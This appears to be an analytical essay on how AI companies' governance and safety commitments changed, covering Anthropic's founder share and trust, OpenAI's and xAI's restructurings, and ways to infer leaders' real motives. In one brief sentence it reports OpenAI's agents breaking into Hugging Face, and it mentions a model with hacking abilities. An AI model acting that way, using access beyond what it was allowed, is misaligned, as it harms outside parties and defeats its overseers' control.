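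Each of the seven founders has one vote on how to use the share, and any four can decide, according to Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live*. Some decisions need a larger majority, according to Libnanews' *Anthropic*. If the founders cannot reach a majority, the share generally follows the votes of the ordinary Class A shareholders in proportion. This is a sensible safeguard because a serious split among the founders would return influence to those shareholders.

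Some evidence suggests that the founders will give up money for the mission. Anthropic said in its filing that it had chosen not to develop image and video generators so that it could use its compute for research and safety, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*. The company also restricted access to Mythos Preview, a model with powerful hacking abilities. The restriction is the stronger evidence, because a company may skip image and video generators simply to concentrate on the products it sells best.

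There are also good reasons to limit investors' power. In La Nación's *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*, Berkeley law professor Stavros Gadinis gave the example of Elon Musk's purchase of Twitter. He said the offer was so high that Twitter's directors could not have refused it without breaching their duties to shareholders, even if they had thought Musk was the wrong owner. The directors of a public benefit corporation can consider more than the price, and founders with most of the votes can reject a merger themselves. According to UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights*, Anthropic acknowledged in its prospectus that the structure would make unwanted mergers and takeover bids harder.

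Some investors also do other business with the company. Zinner (2026) reported in *Anthropic After the IPO* that Broadcom supplies Anthropic with computing equipment and bought about $1 billion of Anthropic's stock on 20 November. A supplier gains when its customer expands quickly, whether or not the expansion is good for safety.

However, Anthropic could have limited investors by letting the trust cast the votes instead of giving them to its founders. When Anthropic introduced the trust, it described the trustees as "financially disinterested". The founders have a great deal of money at stake, even though they have pledged to give most of it away. If the aim was to keep financial pressure out of important decisions, the trustees were the more obvious choice.

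The best reason to prefer the founders is that they know more about AI. Trustees include Ben Bernanke, a former head of the US Federal Reserve, and Richard Fontaine, an expert on national security. Thezvi thinks the trust looks designed for good governance in general rather than for AI safety. If the founders acted on a danger that the trustees did not understand, it would help that investors could not remove them for it. But the founders already have plenty of influence through their expertise, because they run the company. Their expertise is also a weaker reason to protect them when outsiders think the founders themselves are being reckless.

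### The seventh director

The trust's ability to restrain the founders depends on one of the board's seven seats. According to early press reports, the trust fills four of them, but La Nación later reported that it fills only three alone. It nominates a fourth director, but nobody can appoint or remove that director without the consent of the board's nominating committee, which the founders are expected to control. The trust therefore has a majority only if the committee accepts its nominee.

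The trustees cannot dismiss Amodei directly, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* explained, so they would need four votes on the board to remove him. Amodei and his sister Daniela hold two of the three seats that shareholders elect, and the founders' votes can decide who holds the third. The trust can replace its own three directors with people who want a new chief executive, but it needs the committee's consent to replace the seventh director. If that director and the three elected by shareholders support Amodei, he stays by four votes to three. Gadinis likewise said that the trustees "may not be able to remove a majority".

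The trust still has some power because it chooses the nominee. A seventh director acceptable to both sides might well vote against the founders in a crisis, but the trust cannot count on that.

The stock-exchange exemption that KSL described allows Daniela Amodei, a founder, to sit on the committee and help reject the trust's choice. Anthropic has that exemption only because the trust can elect most of the board.

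The founders may also be able to overrule the trust by acting together with the employees, as thezvi concluded from the prospectus. Employees other than the co-founders can hold Class E shares, which give them votes on certain special matters but no profits. Those votes are almost entirely in proportion to the shares employees have pledged to charity. NDTV Profit also described the votes as covering limited matters but didn't mention a power over the trust, so thezvi's conclusion is plausible but not certain. How easily the founders could use such a power would depend on the majority it required.

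Employees who give away much of their wealth might be good judges of when to overrule the trust, but they might also side with the people they work for, as most of OpenAI's staff did with Sam Altman in November 2023. Requiring employees' support for an override protects the trust only if they are willing to oppose the founders.

### Stricter for investors, looser for founders

The final structure constrains investors more and founders less than the first draft of the prospectus did. Under that draft, shareholders could have outvoted the founders on mergers, proposals and three of the directors, while the trust controlled the other board seats. Now shareholders cannot outvote the founders when the founders agree with one another. Only the trust can still restrain them, and its majority depends on a committee that includes a founder.

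The founders lost a check from investors that is often a bad one, since investors usually want faster growth. But investors can also want more caution. If a model broke into other companies' systems and Anthropic faced large lawsuits, shareholders might reasonably want new directors before it happened again. They can still sell their shares, which may put some pressure on the founders, but they can't replace the directors.

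The arrangement could also last a long time, in effect postponing the trust's full authority until most of Anthropic's founders have gone. Legal 500 noted that the founder share has no fixed expiry date. Libnanews reported that even once too few founders remain, another 450 days must pass before the company takes the share back without payment. After that, KSL reported, the board will split into three groups that serve three-year terms, so shareholders will still be unable to replace it quickly. The trust will keep its right to appoint directors and, in thezvi's view, will then run the company.

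Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell's Tech Policy Institute, told La Nación that the real test would come when the public benefit became costly. The Class F share lets the founders delay a dangerous model even if investors object. But if the founders want to release the model and the trustees object, the trust has three votes on the board and needs a fourth, which isn't guaranteed.

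## What a stated reason can reveal about its author

People can have a good argument for a change and still make it for another reason. The cost of chips justified OpenAI's decision to take on investors in 2019, even if its leaders mainly wanted to get rich. A leader can also act sincerely on a bad argument. To explain why the companies loosened their rules, we have to find out which reasons influenced the people who made the decisions.

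### Reasons that justify, move and persuade

A *justifying reason* counts in favour of an act, whether or not anyone thinks of it. A *motivating reason* is what led the person to act. A *presented reason* is what the person tells a particular audience. Suppose a manager closes a small office. The closure saves money, which justifies it. She closes it because she dislikes the person who runs it, and she tells the staff that working in one building will bring them closer together. Saving money could also have been her reason in all three senses.

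In *Situated actions and vocabularies of motive* (1940), the sociologist C. Wright Mills treated motives more as words people use to justify their own actions or explain other people's than as forces inside a person. Each social setting has its own stock of acceptable words, which he called a vocabulary of motive. A banker can give profit as the reason for a decision, but a priest who did so would cause a scandal.

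Lévesque (2026), in *Public Good or Private Gain?*, pointed out that Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic describe their missions in very similar terms despite their different legal structures. So when a leader says a change will benefit humanity, we learn little about why he made it. Lévesque also concluded that these companies all resolve conflicts in favour of financial interest. But even if they do, a leader who had honestly changed his mind about risk might make the same profitable choice.

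People also use these vocabularies against each other. Bloomberg's *Musk Put on Defensive Over His Financial Commitment to OpenAI* (2026) reports that Elon Musk, in his lawsuit against OpenAI, testified that what his co-founders "really wanted" was a for-profit company in which they owned as much as possible. OpenAI replied that he was suing to help his own AI company, xAI. Each side claimed to serve the mission and accused the other of self-interest. Mills would have expected this regardless of which side was right.

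Motives matter as well as what people say about them. *Reexamining Mills on Motive* (1991) complained that sociologists had largely stopped studying motives and studied talk about motives instead. Talk can also affect behaviour. Mills noted that people often ask themselves beforehand how they could defend an act, and may hold back if they have no acceptable answer.

### When cheap talk is informative

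*Strategic Information Transmission* (1982), by the economists Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel, shows how much a listener can learn from cheap talk. In their model, one person knows something and another has to act on what the first says. The speaker faces no direct penalty for lying, but the listener knows what the speaker wants and takes that into account.

Suppose a company needs some amount of freedom from its old rules, on a scale from 0 to 100, and only its leader knows the number. Outsiders think every number is equally likely and want to grant exactly what the company needs. The leader wants 10 points more. If outsiders believed any exact number the leader gave, a leader whose company needed 50 would claim 60. Outsiders would learn to discount the claim, the leader would exaggerate further, and exact numbers would become useless.

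A vaguer statement can still be informative. Suppose the leader says only that the need is "modest", meaning below 30, or "great", meaning above 30. Outsiders then grant the average of the range, which is 15 or 65. A leader whose company needs 20 would like 30, which is closer to 15 than to 65, so he does best by truthfully saying "modest". If the company needs 40, he would like 50 and does best by truthfully saying "great". But if the leader wanted 25 points more than the company needed, no statement would be informative, because wherever the line between "modest" and "great" was drawn, some leaders with a modest need would gain by claiming a great one.

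By this reasoning, OpenAI's rough claim that it needed far more money than donors would give can be credible even though the company had an interest in making it. Its more precise claims about which protections it had to remove deserve less trust.

### The audiences

Talk is less cheap when a false or careless statement could cost the speaker something. That cost depends on who is listening.

| Audience | Costly to admit | Costly to leave out |
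|---|---|---|
| Staff | That money or power drove the change | The mission that many of them joined to serve |
| Investors | That safety rules may reduce returns | The same rules, if they could affect the share price |
| State attorneys general | That insiders gain at a charity's expense | What the charity receives, and how it will pursue its purpose |
| Courts | Facts that help the other side | Truthful answers and documents that the court demands |

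Sam Altman addressed his May 2025 explanation to OpenAI's employees, who can leave, as most of the staff threatened to do in November 2023. We should therefore expect it to emphasise the mission whatever his motives were.

Because investors can sue over false statements, a prospectus is fairly reliable about facts such as who holds the votes. A jury found that Musk had defrauded Twitter's investors during his purchase of the company, and the judge called it "readily apparent" that he was liable for two false statements, according to Law360's *Musk Fights Uphill To Toss Fraud Verdict Of Twitter Buyout*. A prospectus is much less reliable about motives, since it would be hard to prove that Anthropic's founders doubt their own fitness to guard its mission.

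Attorneys general can block a charity's plans, and critics had urged them to block OpenAI's. Fortune reported that when OpenAI agreed to keep nonprofit control, Altman said it would "maybe be easier" to raise money as a "fully normal company", but cited the mission as a reason not to become one. That reason would appeal to officials whose job was to protect the charity.

In court, witnesses risk prosecution for lying, and each side can demand the other's private records. One of Musk's court filings quoted Greg Brockman's private diary, as OpenAI showed in *The truth Elon left out*. Such records often reveal more about motives than the verdict does. A jury rejected Musk's lawsuit in May 2026 (Tabios, 2026, *Jury rejects Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*), but a defendant can win a case whatever its motives were.

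### Three explanations and their predictions

A useful way to define each explanation is to ask what would have kept the old rule in place.

- New beliefs: the leaders changed their minds about the risks of AI, or about which rules reduce them. With their old beliefs they would have kept the rule, even under the same pressure.
- New incentives: keeping the rule became more costly for the leaders or their company, or dropping it became more rewarding. With their old incentives they would have kept it, whatever else they had come to believe.
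- Never binding: from the start, the people whom the rule limited could drop or rewrite it at little cost to themselves. They would have done so under the first serious pressure.

The last two are easy to confuse because in both cases the leaders respond to pressure. They differ in how much pressure the rule could withstand. A rule that cost a company large profits for years was binding, even if its leaders eventually dropped it for money.

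| | New beliefs | New incentives | Never binding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timing | Soon after new evidence or arguments, even if the rule costs little | When money, rivals or a deadline make the rule more expensive | When the rule would first cost something serious |
| Wording | Names the old belief and explains why it was wrong | Stresses need and outside pressure | Calls the rule provisional, or points to a clause that allowed the change |
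| Private records | Doubts about the rule come before talk of what the company would gain | Talk of money or rivals comes before the new arguments about safety | Founders ask for a way out when they write the rule |
| Replacement | A different rule aimed at the same danger | A rule without the expensive part | A rule with another easy exit |

Wording is the weakest of these tests because leaders choose their words knowing how outsiders will interpret them. Private records are better, unless the writer expected them to become public. The new rule is also good evidence because the company has to follow it, although a leader whose beliefs have changed may sincerely think the burdensome part of the old rule was useless.

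The same change can have more than one explanation. Leaders may find a belief easier to accept when it is profitable, and a rule with an easy exit lets them act on fairly small incentives. People in the same company may also have different reasons. Holden Karnofsky wanted to change Anthropic's safety policy because he thought it was badly designed, but a founder who approved the new version may have cared more about keeping up with OpenAI.

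### An example with numbers

Suppose we want to know the main cause of one change and start by giving each of three explanations a probability of one third. When we get new evidence, we multiply each explanation's probability by how likely that evidence would be if the explanation were true, then divide the results by their total so that they add up to 1.

A statement helps us choose between explanations only if it is more likely under one than another. Suppose the company announces that the change serves its mission. If it was 90% likely to say this under every explanation, the probability of each explanation stays at one third. The same would be true if the chance were 20%.

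Now suppose the company loosened the rule just before it would first have had to give something up to comply. Leaders whose beliefs had changed could have acted at any time, so we might give this timing a likelihood of 0.3. They would be more likely to act just then if their incentives had changed or the rule had never been binding, so we might use 0.6 for each. The probabilities become 0.2 for new beliefs and 0.4 for each of the other two explanations.

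These likelihoods are invented, and others could reverse the result. The table gives the numbers in the order beliefs, incentives, never binding.

| Assumption | Likelihood of the timing | Resulting probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Leaders with new beliefs could have acted at any time | 0.3, 0.6, 0.6 | 0.20, 0.40, 0.40 |
| New evidence about the danger arrives just as the rule is about to bite | 0.6, 0.6, 0.6 | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 |
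| New evidence arrives then, but the pressure began years earlier | 0.6, 0.3, 0.3 | 0.50, 0.25, 0.25 |
| Leaders can ignore a weak rule without rewriting it | 0.3, 0.6, 0.1 | 0.30, 0.60, 0.10 |

The second assumption is realistic for safety policies. Companies learn most about whether a model is dangerous when it gets close to a threshold, which is also when the policy is about to become expensive. So suspicious timing is weaker evidence against a company that loosens a safety policy than against one that loosens a profit cap.

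In the original example, timing doesn't help us tell whether incentives changed or the rule was never binding. Suppose a memo then turns up in which the founders asked for a way out when they wrote the rule. If the likelihood of such a memo is 0.4 when the rule was never binding and 0.1 under each of the other two explanations, the probability that the rule was never binding rises from 0.4 to about 0.73. The probability of new incentives falls from 0.4 to about 0.18, and that of the remaining explanation falls from 0.2 to about 0.09.

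But if a hostile lawyer picked the memo out of thousands of pages, he might have found something equally damaging whichever explanation was true. If the likelihoods of finding such a memo under the three explanations were 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4, the probabilities of the explanations would be about 0.18, 0.35 and 0.47. Most of the private records from OpenAI's early years became public through a lawsuit, so this caution applies to them.

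### xAI's silence

Musk's company xAI, which he has since folded into SpaceX, loosened a constraint and does not appear to have publicly explained why. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Company Structure and Mandate* (2026), xAI began in Nevada in March 2023 as an ordinary for-profit company. A month later it became a benefit corporation, Nevada's version of a PBC, and adopted the purpose of having "a material positive impact on society and the environment". It "quietly" gave up this status in May 2024. CNBC and Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a nonprofit that works on AI risk through the courts, made the change public in August 2025.

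The status had required xAI to publish a yearly report on its public impact, with an outsider's assessment, according to The Decoder's *xAI follows OpenAI and Anthropic with benefit corporation structure*. Nevada law allows lawsuits over failure to deliver or post the report or to pursue the stated purpose (Public.Law's *NRS 78B.030*). A company can end the status by amending its articles (Justia's *NRS 78B.120*, 2019), but the Nevada Legislature requires approval by at least two-thirds of the owners' votes. So xAI needed its owners' consent to drop the status, even though it told the public nothing.

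Outsiders can check and rebut a company's reasons for loosening its rules only if the company states them. OpenAI's critics could challenge its December 2024 plan before it took effect, and the company changed the plan. xAI stopped being a public benefit corporation about fifteen months before its critics found out. In his May 2025 letter, a year after the change, Altman still cited xAI as an example of such a corporation.

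xAI's silence also tells us about its audience. OpenAI had to satisfy attorneys general because a charity controlled it, but xAI had no charity and no public shareholders. OpenAI's fuller explanations may therefore reflect the demands of its audience rather than greater honesty.

Silence is slightly less likely if a leader's beliefs changed, since a leader with a new view about safety has a respectable reason to give. If silence has a likelihood of 0.6 under new beliefs and 0.8 under each of the other two explanations, and all three start out equally probable, the probability of new beliefs falls to about 0.27 and the others rise to about 0.36 each. The change should be small because companies often keep quiet on legal advice. Axios' *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI* (2026) reports that Musk could avoid elaborating on xAI's for-profit status at the trial in April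 2026 because SpaceX was in the quiet period before its share offering. But that quiet period cannot explain why xAI was silent in 2024.

Musk said under oath that for-profit status "creates some safety risk" and agreed that xAI suffered from it, Bloomberg reported. This admission hurt his case, so it is better evidence of what he believes than his claim that his companies are "socially beneficial", which AP's *Elon Musk spars with OpenAI attorney in trial* (2026) reported. Malay Mail's *Musk grilled on AI profits at OpenAI trial* (2026) reported that he also said there was nothing wrong with a for-profit organisation and that "you just can't steal a charity". That is a consistent defence of running xAI for profit, but it does not explain why xAI gave up the extra duties of a benefit corporation, which is also a for-profit company.

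xAI's court filings are more informative than its silence. The company sued OpenAI in November 2024 and described itself to the court as a benefit corporation as late as May 2025, the Future of Life Institute found. If its lawyers did not know that the status had ended, it probably had little influence on how the company worked. If they did know, they apparently thought the label was useful without the duties. Musk testified that OpenAI's nonprofit status had given it a "halo effect", as Reuters' *Elon Musk testifies at trial that OpenAI's nonprofit status gave it 'halo'* reported, and xAI may have wanted a similar benefit. Both possibilities fit a constraint that was never binding better than a change of belief, although an outside lawyer who copied an old description by mistake would fit any of the three explanations.

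## Did the leaders' beliefs about risk change?

A leader who changes his mind about AI may have changed any of five different beliefs. The table lists each belief with the public justifications that cited a change in it.

| Belief | Where leaders cited a change in it |
|---|---|
| How likely a catastrophe is | Nowhere clearly; Altman's May 2025 letter comes nearest |
| Which danger matters most | Altman's May 2025 letter, on AI for everyone instead of a trusted few |
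| What AGI costs | OpenAI in 2019, 2024 and 2025 |
| How many companies will build AGI | Altman's May 2025 letter |
| Whether one company's restraint helps | Anthropic in February 2026 |

In their main announcements, OpenAI and Anthropic never defended a looser rule by claiming that AI had turned out safer than they had feared. They mostly wrote about money, competitors and politics. The best-documented change of belief, Ilya Sutskever's in 2017, was about how much hardware AGI would need. Anthropic cites none of these beliefs in its case for its founders' Class F share, because that case is about who should be in charge.

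Leaders may still have become less worried without saying so. Their statements about risk over the years are the obvious place to look.

### What Altman has said about the danger

Altman used some of his strongest language about AI risk before OpenAI existed. In *Machine intelligence, part 1*, a February 2015 blog post, he called superhuman machine intelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". He thought an engineered virus was a more likely disaster, but unlikely to kill every human being.

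That June he told an audience that AI would "probably most likely lead to the end of the world", and that there would be great companies in the meantime. *Sam Altman Investing in 'AI Safety Research'* (Galef, 2015) also quoted him as saying that if he were president he might commit $100 billion to AI safety research. The first remark sounds like a joke. Taken literally, it puts the chance of doom above 50%, far more than anything in the blog post implies.

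In May 2023 Altman signed a short public statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war (Bove, 2023, *Sam Altman and other technologists warn*). The statement was about priorities and gave no probability. So he was still publicly treating extinction as a serious possibility four years after OpenAI took on investors and 19 months before it proposed to end nonprofit control.

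His May 2025 letter to employees sounds much more optimistic. He wrote that AI would not all be used for good, but that "the good will outweigh the bad by orders of magnitude". If he meant to include extinction, he was estimating the risk as very low. Suppose a catastrophe would be as bad as success would be good. With a 10% chance of catastrophe, the expected good would be only 9 times the expected bad. "Orders of magnitude" means at least 100 times, which requires a chance of about 1% or less. If extinction is worse than success is good, the chance has to be even lower.

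But the sentence is about how people will use AI, and Altman gives trust in humanity as his reason. Trusting users is not a reason to think a system won't escape everyone's control. Someone could expect a thousand good uses of AI for every bad one and still put the chance of losing control at 10%. Reading the sentence as a claim only about use fits the wording better, and read that way, the letter contains no new estimate of the chance of extinction.

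Altman's later remarks don't settle whether his beliefs about risk changed. In July 2026 he said that AI probably would not kill everyone, but he declined to give a number (TMZ's *OpenAI's Sam Altman Won't Put a Number on A.I. Wiping Out Humanity* (2026)). In September he told Fortune that he did not know how anyone could estimate the risk, and that even 10% would be unacceptable. "Whether it's 10 or eight or six", he said, companies had to act to avoid it (CNA's *OpenAI's Altman won't do IPO this year, calls AI extinction risk 'unacceptable'* (2026)). Mint's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman says Astra is no existential threat* reported that he also said OpenAI had never taken a 10% risk and that Astra, its flagship model, was no existential threat. He admitted, however, that no laboratory had solved alignment.

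Altman has never published risk estimates that can be compared over time. His tone was grave in 2015 and 2023, optimistic in the letter that ended the profit cap, and grave again in 2026. He may have been less concerned when he wrote the letter, or he may have sounded optimistic because he was trying to persuade employees that a change was good.

### From a trusted few to everyone

One passage in the letter does describe a change of mind. Altman recalled that in OpenAI's early days, many people around it thought AI should be "in the hands of a few trusted people". OpenAI now wanted to put it in everyone's hands, which he called "democratic AI".

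OpenAI's leaders may have decided that AI is safe enough for everybody to use, or they may have come to worry more about a small group holding all the power.

OpenAI's experience with GPT-2, a language model from 2019, supports the first interpretation. Altman (2026) recalled in *Our principles* that OpenAI had been nervous about releasing the model's weights, and that this led it to release models step by step so that society could adapt. He now calls the nervousness "a misplaced worry". But GPT-2 was weak by today's standards, and its harmlessness is little evidence that superhuman AI would be harmless too.

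The second has more support. In the letter, Altman wanted democratic AI to win "over authoritarian AI". A year later, in *Our principles*, he contrasted a future in which a handful of companies control superintelligence with one in which people hold power in a decentralised way. In July 2026 he said he was terrified of a world where real fears about AI become a reason to let only a small group have it, according to OKDIARIO's *Sam Altman, CEO de OpenAI (41 años)* (2026). In August he told a podcaster that he also worried about AI escaping human control, but thought that fear of this could concentrate power too, because frightened people would trade away liberty for safety (SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman voices fears* (2026)).

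So the passage probably reports a different danger more than a smaller one. The two dangers, monopoly and accidents, call for nearly opposite remedies, because wide access prevents a monopoly but makes accidents more likely. Slate Star Codex's *Should AI Be Open?* (2015) made this criticism within days of OpenAI's launch. It imagines a world in which anyone can build a nuclear bomb as easily as a Model T car, but any mistake in building one will blow up half the planet. To stop one country from monopolising the bomb, the elites send instructions to every household, and within a week both hemispheres have been destroyed.

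The worry about concentrated power may not have been new to Altman. Elektor's *OpenAI* recounts that at OpenAI's launch he said AI should be "made freely available to everyone" and should not be a single entity a million times more powerful than any human. *Not For Private Gain* records that in 2017 he gave a related reason for being a nonprofit: "we don't ever want to be making decisions to benefit shareholders". The letter attributes the old belief in a trusted few to people "around OpenAI" and doesn't say that Altman shared it. For him, the passage may be a return to what he had said publicly ten years before.

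The larger problem is that a fear of concentrated power is a poor reason to remove a profit cap that was partly a protection against it. Someone who had become more afraid of concentration should have wanted to keep the cap or replace it with something equally strong. Altman could reply that serving everyone takes an enormous amount of compute, and that only selling ordinary shares could raise the money for it. In that case, the cost of compute would justify the change, and his new view of the danger would only explain what the money is for.

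People can also use a technology without controlling it. A billion people can use ChatGPT, but OpenAI decides what it will answer, what it costs and when to withdraw it. As of August 2026, the company had released two smaller models that anyone could download and run, but its most powerful models were still closed. Altman himself wrote in *Our principles* that key decisions about AI should be made through democratic processes, not by laboratories alone. But none of OpenAI's structural changes gave its users a vote.

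### Amodei's probabilities

Dario Amodei has been more willing to give numbers. His best-known estimate, from 2023, is a 10% to 25% chance of catastrophe. *Sam Altman addresses AI doomsday fears in new interview* (Shontell, 2026) still attributed that range to him. When an interviewer pressed him for his "p(doom)" in September 2025, he said he hated the term but put the chance that things go "really, really badly" at 25%, according to Axios' *Amodei on AI* (2025). In a 2026 interview he again gave 10% to 25%, this time for the collapse of civilisation, and argued that Anthropic's work lowers that chance.

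P(doom) is shorthand for a person's best guess at the chance that AI causes an existential catastrophe. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) cautioned that there is no scientific way to work out the odds. One person's guesses over time are also hard to compare, because they may cover different outcomes or periods. Things could go "really, really badly" without anyone dying, for instance if a dictator used AI to rule permanently, and an estimate for the next ten years should be lower than one for the next hundred. Amodei first gave a range and later gave its upper end, which is therefore weak evidence that he became more worried, but there is no sign that he became less worried before Anthropic loosened its safety policy.

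*The Adolescence of Technology* (Amodei, 2026), published in January 2026, a month before version 3.0 of the Responsible Scaling Policy, was also grave. Amodei wrote that humanity was about to receive "almost unimaginable power" and that it was deeply unclear whether its institutions were mature enough to wield it. He rejected "doomerism", meaning both the belief that doom is inevitable and a quasi-religious way of thinking about risk. He also criticised people who had called for extreme measures in 2023 and 2024 without the evidence to justify them. That criticism may help explain why he could worry about AI and still dislike a promise to pause, but he was writing about the public debate, not his own company's policy.

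By September 2026 Amodei had stopped giving a single figure. NDTV's *Can AI Kill Humans?* reported that he told CNN the chance of disaster was "not all that high" overall, but would be very low on the right path and higher on the wrong one. He said a fixed percentage made the outcome sound like a roll of the dice, when it depended on what companies and governments chose to do.

His point can be put as a formula. Let *s* be the chance that the world takes the right path, and suppose the chance of catastrophe is 2% on that path and 40% on the wrong one. The overall risk is then

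2% × *s* + 40% × (1 − *s*)

The overall risk is about 10% if *s* is 79% and about 25% if *s* is 40%. These inputs are invented, but they show that a leader could move from one end of Amodei's range to the other by becoming more pessimistic about governments or rivals, without learning anything about the technology. His estimate of the overall risk may also stay the same while his beliefs about its parts change a great deal.

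Public estimates like these may be too low or too high. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, claimed that many executives choose sensible-sounding words for the press but "express fear privately". Amodei largely agreed with Coxon when CNN asked him. But Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reported that many people saw a colleague's warning, made the week of Coxon's claim, as calculated fear marketing ahead of Anthropic's share offering. Warnings can advertise how powerful a product is, although it is hard to see how frightening people would help a company that was about to ask them for money.

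### The statements beside the dates

The table pairs each leader's statements with the next loosening at his company.

| Date | Statement about risk | Next loosening |
|---|---|---|
| February 2015 | Altman: superhuman AI is probably the greatest threat to humanity's existence | March 2019: OpenAI takes on investors |
| May 2023 | Altman signs the statement on extinction risk | December 2024: OpenAI proposes to end nonprofit control and the profit cap |
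| May 2025 | Altman: good will outweigh bad "by orders of magnitude" | In the same letter: OpenAI will end the cap |
| September 2025 | Amodei: 25% chance that things go "really, really badly" | February 2026: RSP 3.0 |
| January 2026 | Amodei: humanity may not be mature enough for the power it is about to get | February 2026: RSP 3.0 |
| September 2026 | Amodei: "We need to slow down" | October 2026: the founders' Class F share, a partial loosening |

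Falling concern doesn't seem to have caused the changes, since the leaders didn't clearly sound calmer beforehand. At Anthropic they sounded at least as worried as before. The last quotation comes from CBS News' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* (2026), an interview Amodei gave only weeks before the prospectus became public. At OpenAI, the only clearly optimistic statement appeared in the announcement of the loosening itself, when Altman had the most reason to sound optimistic.

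### What Karnofsky changed his mind about

Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite of Anthropic's policy, has said more than either chief executive about which of his beliefs changed. He attributed the revision to design flaws, not to any new discovery about regulation. He also wrote that he did not believe today's AI systems posed a high risk of catastrophe, and that the revision was not a response to any such belief.

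Someone who thinks present AI risk is low may still think future risk is high. Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, has said that the danger from present models is low, but that the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade is above 10%, because AI systems may soon improve themselves until they are superintelligent (Fox Business' *Anthropic researcher says AI has over 10% chance to 'kill all humans'*). Karnofsky did not give a number, but he doubted that either version of the policy could keep risks low on a voluntary basis.

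He also does not claim to have lost faith in companies pausing on their own, since he never meant these policies to bring about such pauses. He was surprised that people came to see Anthropic's policy as a hard promise that would be very difficult to revise.

His beliefs did change on two narrower points. He no longer expects a clear line between safe and dangerous models, and he now thinks binding commitments are harder to get right than he had supposed, because a company may end up bound to something that doesn't improve safety. Both beliefs are about which rules reduce risk, so they could justify a new policy even if the danger itself had grown.

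The timing supports his case a little. He began pushing for the change in February 2025, a year before it happened and three months before Anthropic first activated its stricter ASL-3 safeguards, so he did not wait until the policy's hardest requirements were about to apply. However, he had joined the company full time only a month before he began pushing, and he published his reasons in February 2026. His account also describes only one employee's beliefs. Jared Kaplan, explaining the change to TIME, put more weight on rivals than on design flaws.

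### Why a worried leader might loosen a rule

Loosening a rule doesn't show that the leaders have stopped taking the danger seriously. The decision depends on how much the rule changes the risk, and we can't infer that effect from the overall level of risk.

Suppose one leader thinks the chance of catastrophe is 30% if her company keeps a strict rule and falls behind, and 28% if it loosens the rule and stays at the frontier, where it can do better research and influence the law. The 28% includes any extra danger from the looser rule. She should loosen the rule even though she thinks catastrophe is fairly likely. A second leader thinks the chance is 1% whatever his company does, and loosens the same rule because it costs money. An outsider who sees only the two decisions cannot tell which leader thinks catastrophe is likely.

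If the first leader's figures were 30% and 31%, she should keep the rule. Her decision therefore depends on a difference of a few points, which is far smaller than the uncertainty in either number. A leader who wants to stay at the frontier for other reasons could easily persuade herself that the difference favours staying. Amodei's claim that Anthropic lowers the risk is about this difference, but he did not say how much Anthropic lowers it.

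Amodei added a second reason to keep going when he told CNN that if AI development went too slowly, "the wrong people will be in charge of the technology". A leader who believes this may fear a company moving too slowly as much as one moving recklessly. In November 2026 a group reported that Anthropic was developing its systems twice as fast as the year before, despite Amodei's calls to slow down (ABC News, *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says*, 2026). His concern could still have been sincere, because he had asked the whole industry to slow down together, and wanting a joint slowdown is consistent with refusing to go first.

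Still, the argument applies only to rules that would make the company fall behind. If a leader defends every loosened rule by citing high risk, outsiders can no longer use his stated concern to predict what he will do.

The same tension appears in Amodei's comments on concentrated power. He told CNN that he was uneasy about private companies controlling so much advanced AI, and that the technology "belongs to all of us", according to International Business Times Australia's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Tells CNN's Anderson Cooper He Fears AI*. The next month Anthropic disclosed that seven people would hold most of the general shareholder votes. He may think that the founders are safer guardians than investors until governments step in, which would not require any change in how dangerous he thinks AI is.

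### What would show a real change

The best evidence of a change in belief would be dated private forecasts. For example, a leader might have written in 2022 that the chance of human extinction from AI by 2040 was 30%, and in 2024 that it was 3%, and explained what he had learned in between. If he wrote both before anyone proposed to loosen a rule, it would be hard to dismiss the change as an excuse. Sutskever's emails about the cost of hardware come close to this standard. No similar record of Altman's or Amodei's views on the likelihood of catastrophe has become public.

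A reason is also more believable if the person giving it did so before it became convenient. Altman's claim about many AGI companies fails this test because in 2023 he already expected many AGIs but still praised the profit cap in the same answer. Karnofsky's claim about design flaws would pass if a memo from early 2025 contained the same criticisms he published a year later.

The safeguards a company keeps are another clue to what its leaders believe. If they thought AI had become less dangerous, they would have a reason to relax all kinds of safeguards. If they thought the danger was as great as ever but that acting alone was useless, they would drop only the safeguards that could put them behind competitors. Anthropic kept its existing ASL-3 protections, added public reports and gave up the promise to pause. This fits leaders changing their minds about acting alone better than it fits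 them lowering their estimate of the danger, although a company that only wanted to avoid burdensome rules would have made much the same choice.

Leaders who loosen rules when they think risk is lower should also tighten them when they think it is higher. In *Our principles*, Altman promised caution under uncertainty and looser constraints "with more evidence". He also expected periods when OpenAI would have to solve serious safety problems before going further. Three months later, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Altman said this was the first safety incident he had felt viscerally, and called it the company's "biggest single redirection" in safeguards and policy. OpenAI paused training, and in September Altman ruled out a share offering that year, partly because of safety.

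That is the clearest sign that Altman's beliefs about danger changed, and it came after OpenAI had finished loosening its structure. He told Fortune that he would be happy to tell investors that OpenAI had to act "extremely against your financial interest" for the good of humanity. A new rule requiring him to do so would be better evidence than his saying he would, because the rule would still apply if he became less worried.

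## Did the leaders' incentives change?

Leaders who still fear AI can loosen a rule because keeping it has begun to harm their interests or their company's. The rule may lose them money, or make it harder to control the company, keep their standing among their peers, meet their obligations to staff and investors, or make sure the company survives. Some of these incentives are respectable. For example, a chief executive who ignored her researchers' pay would soon lose the people she needs to do the research.

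An incentive can bribe a leader or bias her judgement. Suppose a surgeon earns a fee for each operation. If she operates on people she knows are healthy, the fee acts as a bribe, even if nobody has broken the law. If she sincerely believes that borderline patients need surgery, but would have thought otherwise on a fixed salary, the fee has biased her judgement. Similarly, a bribed leader makes a change she thinks is bad for the mission, while a leader with biased judgement believes the change is good for the mission, partly because she stands to gain from it.

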